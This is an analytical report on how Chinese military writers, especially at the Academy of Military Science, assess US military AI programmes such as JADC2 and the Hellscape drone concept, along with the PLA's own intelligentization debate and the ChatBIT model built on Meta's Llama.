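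Solen found no proposals for countering the concept in the PLA sources, which ran from 2017 to May 2020. Secrecy could explain their absence, but Solen also thought the PLA generally doubted that the Americans could carry out the concept. That judgement is now more than six years old. A chapter from the USCC, a congressional commission, *China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities* (2024), reports that some Chinese observers think dispersed and better integrated forces could help the Americans survive Chinese attacks. In *Investments in the U.S. military Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, civilian economists Hou and Zhang (2024) also credit JADC2 with some results but expect further difficulties.

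### Why PLA writers see a weakness in the network

Li and Zheng stress how much all-domain operations depend on space and cyberspace. They write, without giving a source, that the US military gets 95 per cent of its reconnaissance intelligence, 90 per cent of its military communications and all of its satellite navigation and weather data through space systems. Every later step, from a common database to orders for dispersed units, also needs a fast and stable network.

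This dependence matters strategically in PLA theory, which treats modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, command posts, weapons and supplies. In this view, a side can lose if the parts of its system stop working together, even if most of its ships and aircraft are intact. Magnuson, in *China Pursues Its Own Version of JADC2*, quotes a Pentagon report on PLA writings about trying to "paralyze adversary information systems" early in a war. By this reasoning, an American force that gains more from its network also loses more when the network fails, though Li and Zheng do not draw that conclusion in print.

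The argument is flawed because the Americans designed JADC2 with such attacks in mind. Kikuchi Shigeo of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies describes it as a new approach to command that assumes interference from the start. General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an American concept "failed miserably" in an October 2020 wargame about Taiwan. According to CSIS, a well-designed network can offer several routes for the same information, so more connections may make a force harder to disrupt. It is still unclear whether JADC2 achieves this. AFCEA's *Probing the Fragility of JADC2* reported in 2021 that some American experts were uneasy about a force in which everything was connected.

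American doctrine also has a non-technical answer in mission command, under which officers know what their commander wants and act on it when they lose contact. Solen found that PLA articles about China's own all-domain operations relied on technology alone, although one PLA brigade had begun to try mission command by 2020. Noon and Bassler think that intelligentization could leave the PLA with highly centralized and vulnerable decision-making. The weakness that PLA writers see in the American network may be at least as serious in their own.

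The PLA is building a counterpart to JADC2. Its concept of Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which the Pentagon dates to 2021, would link Chinese forces "from cyber to space" and direct them at weak points in an opponent's system. US officials quoted by the South China Morning Post see it as a response to JADC2, but the PLA had its own reasons for linking its forces. Xi told the army at the end of 2015 to prepare for all-domain operations, before the US Army published its first multi-domain paper. Kania's *Command Confrontation* (2025) likewise finds that the PLA did not simply copy foreign ideas about command.

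### Replicator and Hellscape

Replicator delivered only hundreds of the thousands of uncrewed systems the Pentagon had promised. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that defending the island requires systems that can finish a mission without human control, because jamming may make communication impossible.

"Hellscape" is a related idea for how to use such systems. Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape", a phrase Rinaldi and Vartanian quote in *Rethinking Denial*. Large numbers of drones would disrupt a Chinese invasion and help the United States overcome its distance from Taiwan and China's ability to keep American ships and aircraft away.

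*Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, proposes a version that Taiwan could build for itself. The Taipei Times (2026) describes a layered defence in which long-range drones in the air, on the surface and under water would attack the invasion force well before it reached the island. Mines, short-range weapons and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, would then attack the ships that got through. The aim is to deter an invasion by making the likely losses too great.

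Chinese officials have responded with scorn. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, quotes a defence ministry spokesman saying that American supporters of Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell". The PLA's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" and predicted that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived.

Easton found that many Chinese military experts are more respectful. They accept the central idea of using cheap drones in large numbers, and some consider it a key to future war. The fighting in Ukraine probably helped persuade them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* cites specialists at two PLA academies, neither of them AMS, who followed how Russia came to rely on attack drones in Ukraine. Some observers also see Hellscape as a ploy to weaken China's resolve over Taiwan and force it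 to spend heavily on defences.

Easton's key findings refer only to "military experts", "observers" and "defense experts", so they are evidence of a wider Chinese debate but not of AMS opinion. Christopher Sharman, who directs the institute that published the study, writes in an introduction to it that senior officials and prominent commentators with PLA ties mocked the concepts, while people in the defence industry were considerably less dismissive. The officials and commentators had reason to discourage Taiwan and its supporters, and arms makers benefit if the PLA takes drones seriously.

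The experts propose lasers on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. Lasers are attractive because a navy that fires an expensive missile at every cheap drone will soon run short of missiles. Rinaldi and Vartanian also treat PLA lasers as a future problem for Hellscape. Electronic warfare would be most effective against drones that need a link to an operator, and much less effective against the autonomous drones the Belfer Center recommends.

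Supply lines may be the more serious concern for the Pentagon. Drones meant to be lost need constant replacement, and the replacements would have to cross the Pacific during a war. Stanley's remarks about Iran suggest the Pentagon is not ready for this, since it was still working out how to supply a fight lasting 90 or 180 days.

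## How AMS scholars describe the competition and what they want the PLA to change

Chinese military writers usually describe the United States as the leader in military AI and China as needing to catch up. Most of those who say so publicly work outside AMS. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study hosted by Lancaster University, quotes at length one of the clearest versions of this view, a 2016 article by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu thought an army could catch up in mechanization by replacing its equipment and in informatization by working at it for long enough, but said of intelligentization that "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. A year later Wang Li, of the state defence group CETC, wrote that the Americans were trying to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

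Others stress the chance to overtake. Writers still use Liu Guozhi's 2017 image of passing on a bend. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (on striving to be first in the intelligentization race), a November 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary, Zhang Xicheng compares preparing for intelligent war to a quiz in which the fastest contestant gets to answer, and says an army that is slightly slow will hardly get another chance to overtake. The newspaper gives no affiliation for Zhang. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology whom Wang and colleagues quote, went further in 2025 and wrote of creating a new generational gap with developed countries' forces, presumably with China ahead this time.

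Both descriptions lead to the advice that the PLA should hurry, and both depend on the doubtful assumption that an early lead in AI will last. The PLA was far behind in precision weapons and networks in 1991, yet by 2014 its battle networks were good enough to worry American officials. Hu would reply that war may come before the PLA can catch up, but that is a prediction about politics rather than technology.

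In a third description, the United States is driving an arms race. In 2024 Shi Haiming and two colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned that a "hegemonic country" with large numbers of autonomous weapons would find it easier to intervene abroad. In the same article, they predict that swarms of uncrewed systems will become the "main actors" in war, so they apparently expect the PLA to join the arms race they criticise.

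AMS scholars have come close to these positions but do not develop them in any of the available texts. In 2017, for example, He Lei called for seizing the initiative, and in 2020 Li and Zheng worried about escalation.

### Zhang Shuangxi's comparison

Zhang Shuangxi made the most recent comparison by a named AMS researcher in an interview with *PLA Daily* on 29 July 2026. He said that the Pentagon had budgeted more than $13 billion for uncrewed and intelligent systems in fiscal 2026, mainly for humanoid combat robots, swarms on land, at sea and in the air, and systems for extreme environments. Russia, by contrast, was using its experience of war to make such equipment harder to jam and more likely to survive, he said.

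Zhang placed China level with the world's leaders overall and ahead in some fields. Zhang cited China's progress in computer vision and language processing, and its total computing power, which Zhang ranked among the world's largest. Zhang argued that China no longer follows others passively or depends on what foreigners will sell it.

This ranking covers Chinese AI as a whole, not the PLA's specifically. Zhang's examples of AI in use are civilian, such as reading medical scans, inspecting factory goods and forecasting the weather. Zhang also makes an uneven comparison between the US military's planned spending and the achievements of China's whole economy. The $13 billion for uncrewed systems is not all for AI, since much of any such budget pays for aircraft and vessels.

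Zhang named three weaknesses. China has done too little original work on theory, algorithms and mathematical models. Some of its most advanced chips, sensors and components for extreme conditions are not good enough. Some research never leaves the laboratory, because the path from theory to prototype to industrial product is too slow. These admissions are less daring than they look, because at a national science conference the authorities themselves had complained of weak original innovation and inefficient spending. The interviewer had just cited those complaints and asked what they meant for AI.

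### What larger surveys of Chinese writing found

Zhang's ranking is more confident than most of what Chinese specialists wrote a few years earlier. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched China's main academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". Bresnick found 130 relevant articles and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the writers believed the United States was ahead in military AI, but also thought AI might let the PLA leapfrog it.

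A sample of articles about obstacles will naturally be pessimistic. Bresnick also counted recommendations as admissions of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but some authors had other motives. In 2020, for example, the vice-chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance complained that domestic sensors were poor and asked for a government policy to fund companies that make them.

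*The US Factor* covers a longer period and a broader selection of 140 articles, published from 1988 to 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Ninety of them mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The writers mostly wanted China to narrow the gap with the United States rather than overtake it. One 2017 article even placed China behind Israel and Russia in the practical use of military AI. Word counts are good evidence of attention, but they don't show whether a writer admired the United States, was alarmed by it, or mentioned it only as a customary introduction.

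Neither study gives a figure for AMS. Bresnick's list of the most common affiliations runs from the National University of Defense Technology, with 14, down to a count of four. AMS is not on the list, so its part in that sample was very small. *The US Factor* says only that most of its authors had ties to military institutes, universities and companies. Zhang's optimism could thus reflect four more years of Chinese progress, the difference between civilian and military AI, or the cheerful tone of the interview, so it is weak evidence that AMS is more confident than the rest of the PLA.

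Wang and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, reviewed more than 100 articles from the 19 months to July 2025. They found PLA researchers concentrating on logistics and on the kill chain, from detecting targets to planning missile paths. They found only concepts for faster decisions and cooperating AI agents, and no evidence of use. Their one explicit link to AMS is uncertain, because they first attribute a 2025 *PLA Daily* article by Lu, Wang and Geng to the Academy's Strategic Consultation Center and two pages later to a brigade of the Eastern Theater Command.

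RAND and CSET differ on how much Chinese scholars worry about escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared that AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes or make a crisis harder to control, while Wang and colleagues found little on the subject. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Bresnick searched for "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", terms that were bound to turn up people worried about those subjects, whereas most of RAND's 16 journals are technical. Wang and colleagues add that the PLA may discuss escalation in classified journals or leave it to civilians.

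### What the writers want the PLA to change

Poor data is the most frequent complaint. China has not fought a war for over four decades, so its engineers have little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are a poor substitute. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote in 2020 that some military data was still on paper and that staff seldom digitized it. The remedies proposed in Bresnick's sample include simulated data, algorithms that learn from few examples, and contracts with commercial data firms. The argument is mainly domestic, since the PLA cannot copy America's combat experience but can make its services share the records they have. Zhang Xicheng makes the same point in the 2026 commentary, calling advanced machines without linked data and trained people no more than "tech ornaments".

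Chinese authors have learned the need for common standards from an American mistake. In a 2021 article on a US roadmap for uncrewed systems, Wang Jiedong and Dong Qiangjian noted that the Americans had delayed expanding their fleets because existing systems could not work together. Other authors in Bresnick's sample found that the PLA was developing uncrewed vessels without robust standards, and wanted common rules for data, algorithms and networks before the problem grew.

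They also wanted better testing, in which a drone would have to pass alone and then as part of a swarm, since a reliable machine can still fail in combination with others. But nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and trials are expensive. Zhang Xicheng proposes taking equipment out of the laboratory and off the display stand and using it in exercises against a serious opponent. Bresnick thinks the US military has similar difficulties with trustworthy AI. This part of the Chinese debate need not be imitation, since engineers who build the same kind of system are likely to run into the same problems.

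Joint command is the clearest case of copying. The PLA created theatre commands in 2015–16 to direct several services together, and *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (Kumar, 2026) traces them to the PLA's study of the Iraq War. The reform came more than a decade after the invasion of Iraq, so the war cannot be the whole explanation. The PLA still lacks joint, multi-domain capability, and many Chinese authors hope AI will provide it.

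PLA leaders' concerns about personnel predate their interest in AI. They have long complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote in 2024 that AI cannot take responsibility, so its users must know what to ask and where the software fails. Wang and colleagues describe proposals for standard AI courses and for temporary postings to big national construction projects where personnel could practise working with AI. They also suggest that the PLA might use AI to make up for weak commanders. This conflicts with the aim of training personnel to use AI well, because an officer who needs software to judge a situation is less able to notice when the software is wrong.

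Human control has both foreign and domestic roots. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes a PLA expectation that people and machines will make decisions together, each making up for the other's limits. The language of keeping a human "in the loop" is American, but the principle also suits an army whose first duty is to obey the Communist Party, which would not want software to take command decisions away from its officers. RAND's survey does not directly support that political motive. It found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", perhaps because everyone takes it for granted.

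The only proposals that depend on an American weakness are cheap swarms that could overwhelm expensive defences, and research on countering an enemy's radar and uncrewed equipment. None of the authors whom these surveys credit with the proposals works at AMS, so the list should not be read as the Academy's programme.

### The chatbot built on Meta's Llama

AMS researchers have used American civilian technology directly. In a June 2024 paper reviewed by Reuters (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Llama 2 13B, a language model that the American company Meta had released for download. According to The Decoder, the researchers trained it further on 100,000 records of military conversations. Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company called this use unauthorized.

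EM360Tech's *Chinese Researchers Used Meta Llama to Develop AI Model for Military Use* names two of the researchers, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, and two AMS bodies, the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The other researchers came from civilian universities. Wuthnow had found few joint projects between AMS institutes.

The paper is solid evidence that AMS researchers adapted an American model, but not that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. Kania had described military-civil fusion in 2017 as a route to AI for the PLA, and the project extended it to a foreign company's product. In February 2025 a PLA social media account attacked Google for relaxing its limits on military AI and warned of "immeasurable risks to the world". The introduction to Zhang Shuangxi's interview states that a country cannot beg or buy its core technologies,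 although AMS researchers had obtained one by downloading an American model.

### Do PLA writers overrate AI?

Some American experts think Chinese theorists exaggerate what AI can do and overlook its vulnerabilities. CSBA's study of Chinese strategists, for example, quotes one who expected *Star Wars* to "become a reality". Takagi (2025) tested this claim in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* by reading all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, 132 of which dealt with intelligentization.

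Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, concluded that the PLA was "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits. The articles discuss biased training data, enemy deception, weapons that escape control, and operations that move faster than political leaders can. Several explain why methods that work on internet data may fail in war, where intercepted signals arrive unlabelled and mixed with fakes.

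The enthusiasm in the articles comes from expectations about future AI. One article pointed out that AI had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam, and inferred that it could well surpass most commanders. The inference is weak because a battle, unlike an exam, does not supply the relevant facts. Another article said that horse manure was a serious problem in London until cars replaced horses, and suggested that today's military problems might disappear in the same way. Listing current defects cannot refute this kind of argument. AI's rapid progress since 2023 has made the argument more plausible, but has not given the PLA the combat data its engineers say they lack. Takagi compares such hopes to the 1920s theory that bombers alone could win wars.

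Other Chinese authors have warned against the same error. Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI would be "detrimental" to modernization, though *The US Factor* found such caution rare in its sample. In October 2026 *PLA Daily* ran *军规先于算法* (on putting military rules before algorithms), which argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armies also changed their organization, tactics and command.

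PLA writers may also mistake American publicity for American capability. *The US Factor* quotes, as typical, a 2020 article that lists US announcements as signs of progress. The article says the US military proposed the Third Offset in 2016 and also released a national AI research plan, but Hagel had announced the strategy in 2014 and the plan came from the White House. Li and Zheng of AMS were more careful. They based their criticism of JADC2 on reports by American auditors, who had no reason to overstate the Pentagon's progress.

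Politics may distort the PLA's learning more than publicity does. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, argues that Xi's purges have made it risky for officers to depart from established policy, because prosecutors could treat this as disloyalty. About 60 per cent of the senior officials purged were operational commanders rather than political officers, and ISW expects lessons from foreign wars to come mainly from the operational side. It concludes that the PLA will struggle to revise its view of future war.

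Criticism has not stopped. Zhang Xicheng complains in the army's newspaper that some units use intelligent equipment with the habits of mechanized war. But he names no unit and urges faster progress towards a goal Xi has already set. Zhang Shuangxi's list of weaknesses similarly followed a national conference. This is what ISW's argument would predict, since it implies that officers may say the PLA is intelligentizing too slowly or badly, but will seldom say that intelligentization is the wrong priority. Li and Du came closest to calling it the wrong priority, and they wrote before the latest purges.
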